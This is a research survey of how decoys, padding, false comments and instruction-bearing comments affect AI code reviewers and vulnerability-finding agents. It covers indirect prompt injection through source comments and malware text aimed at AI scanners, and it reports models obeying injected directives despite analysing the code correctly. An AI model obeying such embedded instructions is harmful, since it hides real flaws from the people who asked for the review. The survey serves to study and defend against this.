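Results from broader coding tasks are mixed on whether newer models handle meaning-preserving changes better. *TREAT* (2025) found GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro much steadier than models that answer without reasoning first, such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which lost more than 20% on average. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), which tests how well models predict a program's output, found some of its largest drops in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

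### Decoys in a whole codebase: RedHerring

Unlike a model reading a single function, which can consider every line, an agent searching a whole codebase has to choose which suspicions to pursue. A decoy can therefore waste the agent's time even if the agent never reports it as a flaw.

In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effort of checking suspicions in 300 runs of an agent using Qwen3.8-Flash. In an average run, the agent formed 32 suspicions and began checking 24 of them. It abandoned 63% of those checks before reaching a conclusion. Checking a suspicion took about 11 times as long as forming one.

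RedHerring is a defence for software owners, who plant safe decoys so that an attacker's agent wastes time on them, but the experiment has the same design as an altered-code test, with an original and a variant of each codebase. Each decoy imitates a vulnerability that once existed in real software, but the dangerous operation sits behind a condition that no input can satisfy. The owner has a proof of this, which would be very hard to establish from the source code alone.

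In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported results on 70 instances from 33 open-source projects, with five decoys in each altered codebase. They tested Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3, all running in the coding agent Claude Code. Every run was limited to three hours and 300 rounds.

To get credit for a vulnerability, the agent had to submit a proof-of-concept input that crashed the program. After each session, a separate program replayed the saved inputs and counted the distinct crashes. Since no input can trigger the decoys, the agent got no credit for reporting them.

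All five models confirmed fewer real vulnerabilities when decoys were present, with drops ranging from 38.7% for GLM-5.3 to 60.4% for Qwen3.8-Flash. The agents spent between 30.6% and 51.5% of their generated tokens (the small units of text that models write) on steps involving decoys. The models that spent the most on decoys also lost the most findings.

Those shares of effort are probably too high, because a whole step counted if any part of it concerned a decoy or if a tool's output in that step included a decoy's name. The crash counts don't have this problem, but Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They also left out Claude and GPT models because these refused the task, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

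The agents had three hours and spent much of that time elsewhere, so they might have found the remaining vulnerabilities with more time. The fall in findings therefore doesn't show that they had become worse at recognizing vulnerabilities.

A follow-up with Qwen3.8-Flash separates the effect of decoys from that of noise. In one version, the researchers replaced the decoys with harmless code behind a simple condition that was always false. In two others, they used partial decoys, one with only the imitation vulnerability and the other with only the hard condition. The full decoys had the largest effect. The harmless code reduced the agent's findings the least, even though the agent used more tokens on it than on either partial decoy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agent read the harmless code without forming a suspicion it then had to check.

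Warning the agent that the code might contain decoys helped only partly. The warned agent still confirmed 37.2% fewer vulnerabilities in code with decoys than in unaltered code. The warning also reduced its findings in unaltered code, possibly because it made the agent dismiss some real flaws.

Some decoys were not well hidden. In a run on the project OpenSC, the agent noticed by step 10 of 300 that several files had odd names and sizes, and guessed that a benchmark's creator had planted them. It decided at step 15 to ignore them, but was still wasting time on them after step 200. Recognizable decoys are a defect in a benchmark, because an agent can use the knowledge that code was planted instead of analysing the program.

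### Does the added code matter, or just its length?

Noise has less consistent effects than decoys. A 2026 study tested ten vulnerability detectors from four architectural families and found that inserting dead code improved performance on the Devign dataset but reduced it on BigVul. *LLMxCPG* (2025) also found that its detector's robustness varied between datasets, in tests that included inserting code that never runs.

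The detectors may have learned different shortcuts from each dataset. For example, if vulnerable functions in the training data tend to be longer than safe ones, a detector may associate length with vulnerability, and any extra lines will make it more likely to predict "vulnerable". Whatever the cause, the effect of dead code on one dataset is weak evidence of its effect on another.

Longer input can also directly reduce the performance of large language models. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though they could retrieve all the relevant information. A drop in performance after code is inserted may therefore be unrelated to the content of the inserted code.

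A flaw's position in a file also affects whether models find it. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) placed each of 15 real web vulnerabilities at different points in files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters, filling the rest of each file with code from the same project. The six models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, found fewer flaws when the file was longer or the flaw came later in it, and position had a stronger effect than file size.

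Code inserted above a flaw therefore both lengthens the input and pushes the flaw further down. Comparing a decoy with the same amount of neutral code in the same place controls for both effects. In the running example, the unused branch, the pointless loop and the decoy each add three lines before the flaw and move it to line 6. If a model succeeds on the first two but fails on the decoy, neither the number of lines nor the flaw's position can explain the failure. To measure the effect of position, the tester can put the same code after the flaw instead.

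Wu and colleagues found that models did better on longer C and C++ functions and that the position of the flaw made no difference. This looks like the opposite effect, but both results can be right. Wu and colleagues were comparing different functions, and a naturally long function may contain more of the context needed to judge it, whereas padding adds none. Their longest group started at 90 lines, and their functions were probably much shorter than the largest files in the other experiment.

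### Faulty decoys and indiscriminate models

A decoy can contain a real flaw by mistake. If the check in the running example used `<=` instead of `<`, an 8-character name would pass it and write nine bytes into the eight-byte `tag`. The benchmark would then mark a model wrong for correctly reporting line 5.

The builder can catch this error by running the decoy on its own with names of 7 and 8 characters, using a tool that detects memory errors. Unreachable decoys need a different check, since running them on a few inputs can't prove that no input reaches the dangerous code. Zhang and colleagues proved that no input satisfied any of the 350 conditions, and checked that every path to the dangerous code passed through one. They also ran each project's own tests and compared the outputs of the original and altered programs.

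A model that flags nearly everything as vulnerable also looks robust, as in SecLLMHolmes. Using a plain prompt, the largest Code Llama model lost none of its correct verdicts in 84 comparisons under trivial alterations. GPT-4 lost 12 with the best of its prompts without worked examples. But in a separate test with the same plain prompt, Code Llama called two patched programs vulnerable in all ten runs, so its verdicts were stable partly because it failed to recognize safe code.

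Methods for handling long inputs can also make models look better at finding vulnerabilities than they are. When Sovrano and colleagues split files into smaller pieces, the share of vulnerabilities that models found rose by an average of 37% compared with whole files, but the models also raised more false alarms. Tests therefore need to add the same noise or decoy to the patched version of the code too.

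## Comments that make false claims about the code

Adding comments is the simplest way to alter a code sample without changing its behavior, because the compiler discards them. Testers don't have to prove that a branch can't run, or decode a rewritten function to confirm that it still has its flaw. If a model reliably finds the overflow in the running example but misses it in the version with the false comment, the added text must be responsible.

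As with inserted code, the tester still needs a harmless addition of similar length for comparison. Some studies count Python's documentation strings as comments. Unlike ordinary comments, these strings stay available to the program while it runs, so changing one could change what the program does, though it rarely would.

### The range of comments in use

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, used the widest range of comments, with eight conditions in all. The five basic ones would look like this in the running example:

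| Condition | Comment above `strcpy` |
|---|---|
| None | |
| Accurate | `/* No length check: a long name overflows buf. */` |
| Neutral | `/* Copy the name into the buffer. */` |
| Mistaken | `/* buf has room for 64 characters. */` |
| Falsely reassuring | `/* The caller has already checked the length. */` |

A neutral comment shows whether adding any text changes the answer. An accurate comment reveals the flaw, so it shows whether the model uses comments at all. A mistaken comment misstates a fact about the code, as an outdated comment might, and the model can discover the error by reading the declaration of `buf`. A falsely reassuring comment gives a reason not to report the flaw, often that someone has already dealt with it. Few benchmarks include all four kinds, although *RustMizan* includes misleading cues alongside its neutral changes.

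### CodeCrash: predicting what a program does

In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested false comments on tasks unrelated to security. They used 800 short Python programs from CruxEval and 479 questions about human-written solutions to LeetCode problems. In output prediction, the model gets a program and an input and has to give the result. In input prediction, which they ran only on CruxEval, it gets the program and the result and has to find an input that produces that result.

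The researchers removed all existing comments to create a baseline, then altered the programs in two ways. The structural changes were renaming identifiers, rewriting conditions in a roundabout form, inserting useless code, and doing all three. The textual changes were false comments on individual lines, such as a claim that a variable was never used, similar messages in print statements, and plausible but wrong hints about the program's behaviour. GPT-4o wrote the messages and the researchers checked that they were false. They also ran every altered program to confirm that it still worked.

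The experiments covered seventeen models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Qwen, all now far behind the best models. The table shows how much their average accuracy on output prediction fell, as a share of their original accuracy.

| Change | Answering immediately | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| All structural changes | 24.6% | 14.6% |
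| False comments on individual lines | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| False print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| False hints in comments | 19.7% | 6.2% |
| Weighted average | 23.2% | 13.7% |

Thornton cites the 23.2% as the effect of misleading language, but half of its weight comes from the structural changes. It is also a relative drop. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 68.8% to about 55.5% with false comments on individual lines, a loss of 13 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms.

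When models answered immediately, the false print statements lowered accuracy about as much as the false comments did, so the wording seems to matter more than whether it appears in a comment. Larger models were usually less affected. False comments on individual lines reduced the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by half and that of the 72-billion-parameter version by 15%.

Letting the models reason step by step helped a lot, especially against false hints, which then reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by only 1.4%. Telling models to ignore comments made almost no difference when they answered immediately. With step-by-step reasoning, the same instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 70% to 82% on the LeetCode programs with false comments on individual lines, still well below its original 92%.

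On input prediction, false comments on individual lines slightly improved the average score. Lam and colleagues explain that many inputs can produce the same result, so a model that wrongly skips part of the program may still find an input that works. This would look like robustness to anyone who saw only the score. False hints, however, reduced accuracy on this task by 20%.

### When reasoning models recheck a correct answer

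Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. All three got more than 93% of the original output questions right, and the structural changes barely affected them. False hints affected their accuracy very differently. o3-mini fell from 100% to 72% on the LeetCode programs at its high-effort setting and lost 20 points at its low-effort setting, so the extra reasoning didn't reduce the loss.

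DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost no more than about two points, but they wrote roughly two to three times as much before answering. On 4 of the 479 LeetCode questions, QwQ-32B wrote more than 32,000 tokens. Lam and colleagues traced one of these failures, in which the model reached the right answer early, noted that the hint contradicted it, and then rechecked its work repeatedly until it was producing "Hmm" thousands of times in a row.

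A false comment can therefore create extra work even when the final answer is right. A test that records only accuracy would miss this, which matters for a reviewer who can do only a limited amount of work on each file.

### Thornton: false comments in security review

In February 2026, Thornton tested whether comments could stop models from finding vulnerabilities. The benchmark has 100 programs (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java), typically 15 to 60 lines long, each with one known flaw. Thornton tested five commercial models on all eight comment conditions, with up to three different prompts, and three open models on only the code without comments and the version with falsely reassuring comments. Of the 9,366 evaluations, 417 failed, mostly because of an unstable connection to Perplexity's model.

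The main comparison used a plain request for a security review:

| Model | Found without comments | Found with falsely reassuring comments | Flaws lost | Flaws gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
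| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

No model's results changed significantly under McNemar's test, which uses only the samples where a model's answers with and without the comments differ. The totals of the last two columns are also close. With the comments present, the models missed 48 flaws they had found before and found 53 they had missed.

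Despite the near-balance, the comments may have affected individual answers. Llama 3.3 gave a different result on 23 samples, almost a quarter of the total. The comments may have helped on some of these samples and hurt on others, but Thornton ran each combination only once, so some or all of the changes may be random.

A prompt warning the commercial models not to trust comments reduced the number of flaws they lost from 14 to 4. A prompt prescribing a fixed method of tracing data through the program reduced it only to 10.

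### How much the null result can rule out

The accurate comments can serve as a check on the benchmark, though Thornton doesn't discuss this. They included explicit warnings about the vulnerability, so a model that used them should have found nearly every flaw. But they raised detection by only 1 to 3 points over uncommented code for four of the commercial models, and not at all for Sonar Pro. Either the models made little use of comments, or the scoring missed some correct reports. Either problem would make it harder to detect the effect of a false comment with this benchmark.

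The detailed results are also consistent with a small effect. All five commercial models scored 2 to 5 points lower with mistaken comments than with accurate ones, a comparison Thornton's significance tests don't cover. Thornton calculates that a model that lost five flaws out of 100 and gained none would give a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual significance threshold. Thornton treats a five-point loss as the smallest that would matter in practice, so the test could miss a loss of that size.

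The scoring is another weakness. A program counted an answer as correct if it contained any one of several keywords for that type of flaw. A falsely reassuring comment may contain the words "SQL injection", and a model that repeats them while declaring the code safe could get credit for finding the flaw, which would hide the effect under study. Thornton argues that any errors cancel out because the keywords were the same with and without comments, but comments that contain the keywords could make this error more common. Thornton checked 74 answers and found one such case among the 14 that involved the more elaborate comments, a sample too small to estimate how common the problem is.

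Those elaborate comments included invented records of security reviews, long accurate descriptions of harmless code, and false arguments citing real standards. Thornton added them only to the first 30 samples, which were easier than the rest. Without comments, the commercial models found 98.0% of the flaws in these samples and 90.5% in the others. Most of the apparent improvement under elaborate comments disappears when the same 30 samples are compared.

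The published figures for this subset also contradict each other. Three of the five commercial models supposedly found every flaw in it, yet a separate list shows that four of the five failed on sample 11. The same list labels sample 20 as Java, although the subset supposedly contains no Java. The evidence that elaborate comments work no better than simple ones is therefore weak.

Thornton wrote all the samples, and each has a single flaw that conventional analysis tools can detect. Real files are longer and often less clear. The comments were also fixed in advance. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found in *ALIBI* that comments adapted to a particular detector misled it more often than simple fixed ones.

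### Does removing comments help?

Thornton reports that deleting comments before the review, so that they can't mislead the model, makes weaker models perform worse because they lose helpful context. The main evidence comes from DeepSeek Chat, which found 93% of flaws with the falsely reassuring comments in place and 89% after Thornton stripped them out.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the main result. DeepSeek Chat also scored 89% on the code without comments, and Thornton had already found that the difference between 89% and 93% was not significant, so the same difference can't show that removing comments is harmful. Most of the comments were also false, so the effect of removing them is weak evidence about the value of genuine ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 found more flaws after the removal, although those rates may not cover the same mix of samples.

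Deleting the original comments improved some models' detection in Li and colleagues' experiments, so the effect probably depends on how reliable a project's comments are.

The most successful defence in Thornton's tests was to give the model the findings of a conventional analysis tool to check. Detection rose to 96.9%, but these tools could already detect every flaw in the benchmark, so the model often received a strong hint. Thornton didn't measure false alarms, which such hints could easily increase.

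### Claims outside the code

A model reviewing code in practice also sees who wrote it, what the user asked for and sometimes the result of an earlier check. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) kept the code fixed and varied this surrounding information. It tested eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their patched versions, and on more than 2,200 vulnerable Java and Python samples.

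All eight models changed some of their verdicts. The wording of the task had the largest effect, followed by the result of an earlier check and then the author's reputation. When the prompt stressed the benefits of recognizing safe code, the models' detection rate for C and C++ vulnerabilities was on average 25 percentage points lower than with a neutral prompt.

The closest parallel to a falsely reassuring comment is a statement in the prompt that an automated analysis had marked the code as safe. This statement reduced the share of vulnerabilities found by 12 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 18 points for Qwen3 Coder. It did not affect GPT-5.2. Oddly, GPT-5.2's share fell by 9 points when it was told that the analysis had marked the code as vulnerable.

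Shahriar and colleagues found that as the prompt changed, the number of real flaws that models found and the number of false alarms they raised rose and fell almost exactly together. Whatever the prompt said, about half of the functions that models called vulnerable really were, which is no better than random guessing on a dataset that is half vulnerable. If models were looking harder at code because it had failed an earlier check, they should have found more real flaws without raising many more false alarms.

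The context therefore changed how readily the models reported a flaw but had little effect on their ability to recognize one. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 changed its verdict from safe to vulnerable after being told that a security expert had written the code, but it named the real flaw in only two of those cases.

### Why the studies disagree

Thornton argues that comments influence a model more when it is writing code than when it is looking for flaws. A comment can directly shape the code being written, whereas a reviewer can check the comment against code that already exists.

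The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks. Thornton compares the null result with success rates of 75 to 100% for misleading text "in generation contexts", but the 100% figure comes from Keuper's 2025 experiment on AI-written reviews of scientific papers, where the model was judging existing work. Studies of code generation may also measure something other than whether models accept false claims. In *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), Munir, Quinzan and Roberts found that small open models often wrote insecure code when a comment told them to, which shows that the models followed an instruction rather than believed a false claim.

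Comments can also mislead models that are judging finished code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether solutions to programming problems were correct. When the comment "correct code" was added, GPT-4o rejected 51% of the wrong Python solutions, down from 63%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 65%, down from 81%. Both models also accepted more of the correct solutions, so the comment made them more lenient overall. CodeCrash also involves reading existing code, and Shahriar and colleagues studied vulnerability detection itself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) likewise distinguishes Thornton's result from other recent findings on security review.

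Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. Most of the models in CodeCrash and all of those in Moon and colleagues' study are older than the commercial models Thornton tested. But Llama 3.3 70B appears in three of the studies, with very different results. With false comments on individual lines, it lost 15% of its accuracy in CodeCrash when it answered immediately, and 8% when it reasoned step by step. In Thornton's test, its detection rate fell by one point. In Shahriar and colleagues' C and C++ test, it found 41 points more vulnerabilities when told that an earlier analysis had marked the code as vulnerable than when told it was safe. That gap should be larger than the effect of adding one comment, because it compares two opposite claims.

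In Thornton's study, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 showed no clear loss even though they started between 53% and 72%, similar to many of the models in CodeCrash. High starting scores therefore don't fully explain Thornton's result.

The amount of false text may matter more. CodeCrash added a false comment at every eligible place in the program, and accuracy fell further as the researchers increased the number of comments. Its false hints also contradicted the program's behaviour, so they were directly relevant to the answer. Thornton's falsely reassuring comments mostly gave reasons to trust the code, so a model could accept that somebody had reviewed a database query and still notice that the query was unsafe.

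How obvious the flaw is probably matters too. Shahriar and colleagues divided 14 common types of vulnerability into those with a recognizable pattern and those that require following the program's state. Claims about the code's author changed detection by an average of 9 points for the first group and 17 for the second. In Thornton's benchmark, the same false comment misled several models on only one sample, a Java program with a complicated series of authorization steps. Three of the five commercial models missed its flaw.

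This explanation fits the results better than a general difference between writing and reviewing. Most of Thornton's flaws were easy for the commercial models to find, so the code itself offered strong evidence against a false comment. Shahriar and colleagues used isolated functions from real projects, which the models could barely tell apart from their patched versions, and limited each explanation to ten words. With so little other evidence, a claim in the prompt could easily determine the verdict. A direct test would add the same comments to code with easy and hard flaws and let the models reason at the same length about both.

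### When the model can't check the claim

Thornton gives an example of a falsely reassuring comment, which claims that a separate gateway has already validated the text in a database query. The benchmark counts the code as vulnerable, but the sample doesn't include the gateway, so a model can't tell that the claim is false.

The running example with the false comment has the same problem if the sample leaves out the caller. In C, it is normal for a function to rely on its caller to meet certain conditions. For example, the documentation for `strcpy` requires the destination to be large enough, and people don't report `strcpy` itself as vulnerable for relying on this. A reader could reasonably take the comment to state a similar condition, in which case the fault would lie with any caller that broke it.

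Including the caller settles the matter:

```c
void handle_request(const char *input) {
    save_name(input);
}
```

If `input` is whatever the user typed, the comment is false and the code is vulnerable. A matching sample can make the same comment true:

```c
void handle_request(const char *input) {
    if (strlen(input) < 16)
        save_name(input);
}
```

A model that relies on the comment without checking it will classify both versions as safe, and one that uses only `save_name` will classify both as vulnerable. To classify both correctly, a model has to check the comment's claim against the caller.

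Some components, such as a company's network equipment, can't be included in a test. The test's builder then has to decide whether the question is about a weakness in the code or an attack that would actually work. Assembling a database query from unchecked text is poor practice even behind a gateway, because someone may later change the gateway's rules or reach the program by another route, so the label CWE-89 (SQL injection) would be defensible. A claim that an attacker could exploit the query today would be much harder to defend.

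The most useful answer in such a case may be conditional, for example that the query is unsafe unless the gateway blocks every dangerous input. A yes-or-no format forces the model to omit the condition. Two careful reviewers who had to do the same could disagree, one answering "vulnerable" and the other "safe". If the benchmark counts only "vulnerable" as correct, it will record the second reviewer as misled by the comment.

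## Comments that give the model instructions

A comment can also tell a model what to do, for example to skip a function or report it as safe. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Someone puts instructions into a web page, an email or a source file, and a model that later processes it may follow them. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions to the model.

Instructions to models appear in real software. The security company Koi found a malicious package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The package contained a string addressed to AI scanners, but its code never used the string. Koi did not know whether the string had ever fooled a scanner.

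### Claims and commands

A comment that gives an instruction is neither true nor false, so a reviewer can't decide whether to follow it by checking it against the code, as they could with a misleading comment's claim. The decision depends on who has the authority to instruct the model. In a code review, that is the person who asked for the review, not whoever wrote the file.

Model developers have written this principle into their rules. OpenAI trains its models to trust system messages most, then developers, then users, and tool output least. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) requires Claude to treat instructions in documents or tool results "as information rather than as commands". For example, if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should not follow them directly but should take into account that the email contains them. Likewise, a model reviewing code should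 disregard a comment that asks it to hide a flaw, but should probably mention the comment.

The right response also depends on the task. Programmers often leave comments describing code they still have to write, and a model asked to finish the program should normally follow them. Munir and colleagues gave ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters partly written web programs in which a comment described an insecure function. Between 77% and 92% of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 2% to 5% on ordinary tasks. But the prompt had told the models to complete the parts marked by those comments, so they were doing what the user asked. The two sets of tasks also differed in content, and Munir and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the comment's effect would require testing the same program with and without it.

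When Shahriar and colleagues' prompt stressed the benefits of recognizing safe code, the models reported fewer flaws. The user is entitled to set the task in the prompt, but a comment in the file asking for the same leniency should have no effect.

### Understanding the code and obeying anyway

Suppose a model reads `save_name`, works out that a 20-character name overflows the buffer, and then answers "not vulnerable" because a comment instructed it to. It gets the same score as a model that missed the overflow, even though it analyzed the code correctly and failed to separate instructions from data. A benchmark that counts both failures as poor understanding of code will underrate the first model's ability to analyze code.

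The opposite mistake is also possible, because a weak model may ignore an instruction only because it can't manage two tasks at once. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. Write s for the task, d for the data, x for an unrelated instruction called a probe, and g for the model. The separation score is

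sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where D measures how much the model's outputs differ when the probe is in the data rather than in the task, and E is the average over many examples. A model that treats the probe the same way in both places scores zero.

To estimate this in practice, Zverev and colleagues used probes whose answers are easy to recognize in the output. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. The practical score measures how many of the probes that the model answers in the task go unanswered when they are placed in the data. A separate utility score measures how often the model answers probes placed in the task. *ASIDE* (2025), a later paper on separating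 instructions from data, uses the same protocol.

The nine models tested are now only of historical interest, but their results show why the two scores need to be separate. GPT-4 answered 83% of the probes in the task, where models are supposed to answer them, but its separation score was only 21%. The much smaller Gemma 2B had a separation score of 73% but answered only 37% of the probes in the task. Zverev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to do the task and answer the probe together.

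The prompt also had a large effect on the score. The researchers had put the data in the user's message, where models normally follow instructions. When they explicitly marked it as data, GPT-4's separation score rose to 95%. A low score can therefore mean that the prompt didn't clearly mark which text was data.

### OI-Bench: measuring interference separately from ability

*OI-Bench* (Liou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to 3,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, logic and common sense. Each question had four options, to which the study added a fifth containing only a directive to choose it. The 16 directives fell into four categories: appeals to authority, rewards, threats, and other instructions such as plain commands or flattery.

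The benchmark measures accuracy on the original questions, accuracy with the directive present, how often a right answer became wrong, and how often the model chose the injected option. The table shows these figures for four of the 12 models, using the category of directive with the largest average effect.

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy with directive | Right answers turned wrong | Chose injected option |
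|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 74% | 20% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 55% | 39% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 86% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 78% | 74% | 10% | 8% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on the original questions, but Gemini's score fell far more when the directive was present. Llama 4 Scout scored about ten points below both without the directive and matched GPT-5 with it. All these models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about their successors.

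The last two columns also differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely chose the injected option, so following the injected instructions can't explain most of its new errors. Some may be ordinary variation between runs, and others may be formatting failures, which the benchmark counts as wrong answers. The model's overall accuracy rose by six points, which Liou and colleagues leave for future work.

Liou and colleagues also used three other models to classify 426,387 responses by how the directive had influenced them. In one response, the model correctly worked out how a satellite's orbital period depends on the radius of its orbit, but still followed the directive and chose the injected option because that seemed safest.

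OI-Bench is an imperfect guide to code review because its directive is part of the question. A model could reasonably mistake the directive for a rule of the test, whereas a comment in a file under review is more clearly data. Liou and colleagues also compared the altered questions only with the four-option originals. Adding a fifth option with no directive would have shown how much of the effect came from having another option.

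### When a comment makes a claim and a request

Some comments both make a false claim about the code and give the model an instruction. Suppose a comment in the running example says that the caller has checked the length, then asks the reviewer not to report the function. The sample includes the caller, which doesn't check the length. If the model answers "not vulnerable", either the claim or the request may have led to that answer. Some of Thornton's conditions have the same ambiguity because they include a request not to report.

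Testing the two parts separately, over repeated runs, would narrow down the explanation:

| Claim alone | Request alone | Both together | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed | found | missed | the model believed the claim |
| found | missed | missed | the model obeyed the request |
| missed | missed | missed | either part is enough |
| found | found | missed | the parts reinforce each other |

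The model's explanation can also help. If the model describes the overflow but still labels the function safe, it probably followed the instruction. If it repeats that the caller has checked the length, it probably accepted that claim. The comparison is better evidence, though, because a stated reason may not be the real one.

A comment's grammar doesn't always show whether it is a claim about the code or an instruction to the model. For example, a comment that a function is outside the scope of the review looks like a claim about the code, but it is about the reviewer's task. If the user asked for a review of the whole file, the comment is in effect an instruction, and the model should treat it as one.

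If the caller does check the length, "not vulnerable" is correct, so the sample can't show whether a model obeyed the comment or checked the code.

### Cloudflare's test on malicious scripts

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a test on code from the company's own network. In March 2026, its researchers found scripts containing text addressed to AI reviewers. They added similar comments to 100 scripts they had confirmed to be malicious or abusive, and used 18,400 calls to seven models to judge them. The published results don't name the models, so readers can't tell how they compare with the models of late 2026.

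The comments affected the models very differently. Without added comments, the models flagged 67% of the scripts on average. One of the cheaper models dropped from 90% to 67% in some conditions, while another rose to 91% in others. Cloudflare concludes that, for most of the frontier models, such comments were more likely to expose a malicious script than to protect it.

File size had a much larger effect. The models flagged nearly all the small scripts but fewer than one in five of the largest, whatever the comments. Cloudflare also had to shorten 47 scripts to fit the models' input limits, so a model may never have received the malicious part. The effect of file size complicates Cloudflare's analysis of the share of each file taken up by comments. That share depends on file length, so comparing scripts by it also compares large scripts with small ones. Comparing each script only with its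 own unaltered copy avoids this problem.

Cloudflare describes the text added in its test both as hidden instructions and as false statements about safety, so a wrong verdict could come from following an instruction or from accepting a false claim. Because every script was malicious or abusive, a rise in detection might mean only that the models became more likely to flag any file with such a comment. Flagging such files is reasonable when screening for malware, where the comment is evidence of the author's intent, but it doesn't help to locate an accidental buffer overflow.

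### Controls for instruction comments

As with false comments, a fair test compares the instruction comment with no comment and with a neutral comment of the same length in the same place. The patched function needs the same three versions. Following an instruction not to report a vulnerability gives the right verdict on patched code, but a model may instead treat the comment as a sign of a flaw and call the code vulnerable. The prompt should give the model a separate place to report suspicious comments, so that it can do so without calling the code vulnerable.

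Testers also need to count wrong verdicts, refusals and malformed answers separately. Suppose a model reviews 100 vulnerable samples and gets 80 right, calls 6 safe, refuses 9 and returns 5 malformed answers. Its detection rate is 93% if the tester leaves out the refusals and malformed answers, and 80% if the tester counts them as wrong. Cloudflare left malformed answers out of some of its counts, although it found that heavy use of comments could make some frontier models refuse or return garbled text. OI-Bench counts every malformed answer as wrong, which makes a formatting failure look like bad judgement.

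The difference matters because an automated system may pass a refused file to a person or let it through. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes malware carrying text meant to make AI scanners refuse to analyse it. A benchmark that discards refusals would not measure this effect.

### Easy to add, quick to date

Like other comments, instruction comments are easy to add and can't alter the compiled program. But test results go out of date quickly, because developers train their models to resist such instructions. Liou and colleagues tried such training on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two training methods reduced the share of right answers that turned wrong from 18% to 15% and 14%, but a warning in the prompt raised it to 31%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the model resisted direct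 prompt injection better in OpenAI's tests, though this doesn't establish how it would handle a comment in a file.

Training can change how a model responds to instructions in comments without improving its code analysis. If a published test ends up in the training data, the model may also learn to recognize that test's comments and still follow others. Reports of results therefore need to include the exact model version, prompt and date, and the results may not apply to a complete review system. Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before analysis, which would stop a model from following their instructions but would also remove accurate comments.

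## Combining several changes in one sample

Strong models now cope with most single changes, so testing them with one change at a time may reveal little. In *CodeMorph*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied 26 kinds of change, one at a time, to two programs from the training data of StarCoder, an older open code model. StarCoder still answered about 94% of the completion tasks on the altered programs correctly. When the researchers made a series of changes to each program instead, accuracy fell by an average of 24.67% across five programming languages.

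Some changes hurt a model's performance only when combined with others. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on fixing bugs in Java. Renaming variables or parameters generally made a significant difference only when the code's structure was also changed.

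The drawback of combining changes is that a failure no longer has an obvious cause. Here is the running example with three of the earlier changes at once:

```c
void f1(const char *v1) {
    char v2[16];
    if (0) {
        puts("unused");
    }
    /* The caller has already checked the length. */
    strcpy(v2, v1);
    printf("Saved: %s\n", v2);
}
```

The flaw is now on line 7 of `f1`. If a model finds it in the original but misses it here, the cause could be the new names, the unused branch, the false comment, or two of these together. To find out, the tester needs a version for every combination of changes, including none, which means 8 versions for three changes and 128 for seven. De Koning and colleagues looked at combinations of at most three kinds of change, partly because larger combinations often appeared in too few samples to analyse.

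### A tree of variants

Arranging the variants as a tree takes less work. The original is at the root, and each variant differs from its parent by one step. In the running example, the original could lead to the renamed version, which could lead to a renamed version with the unused branch. Comparing a variant with its parent shows what the last step added.

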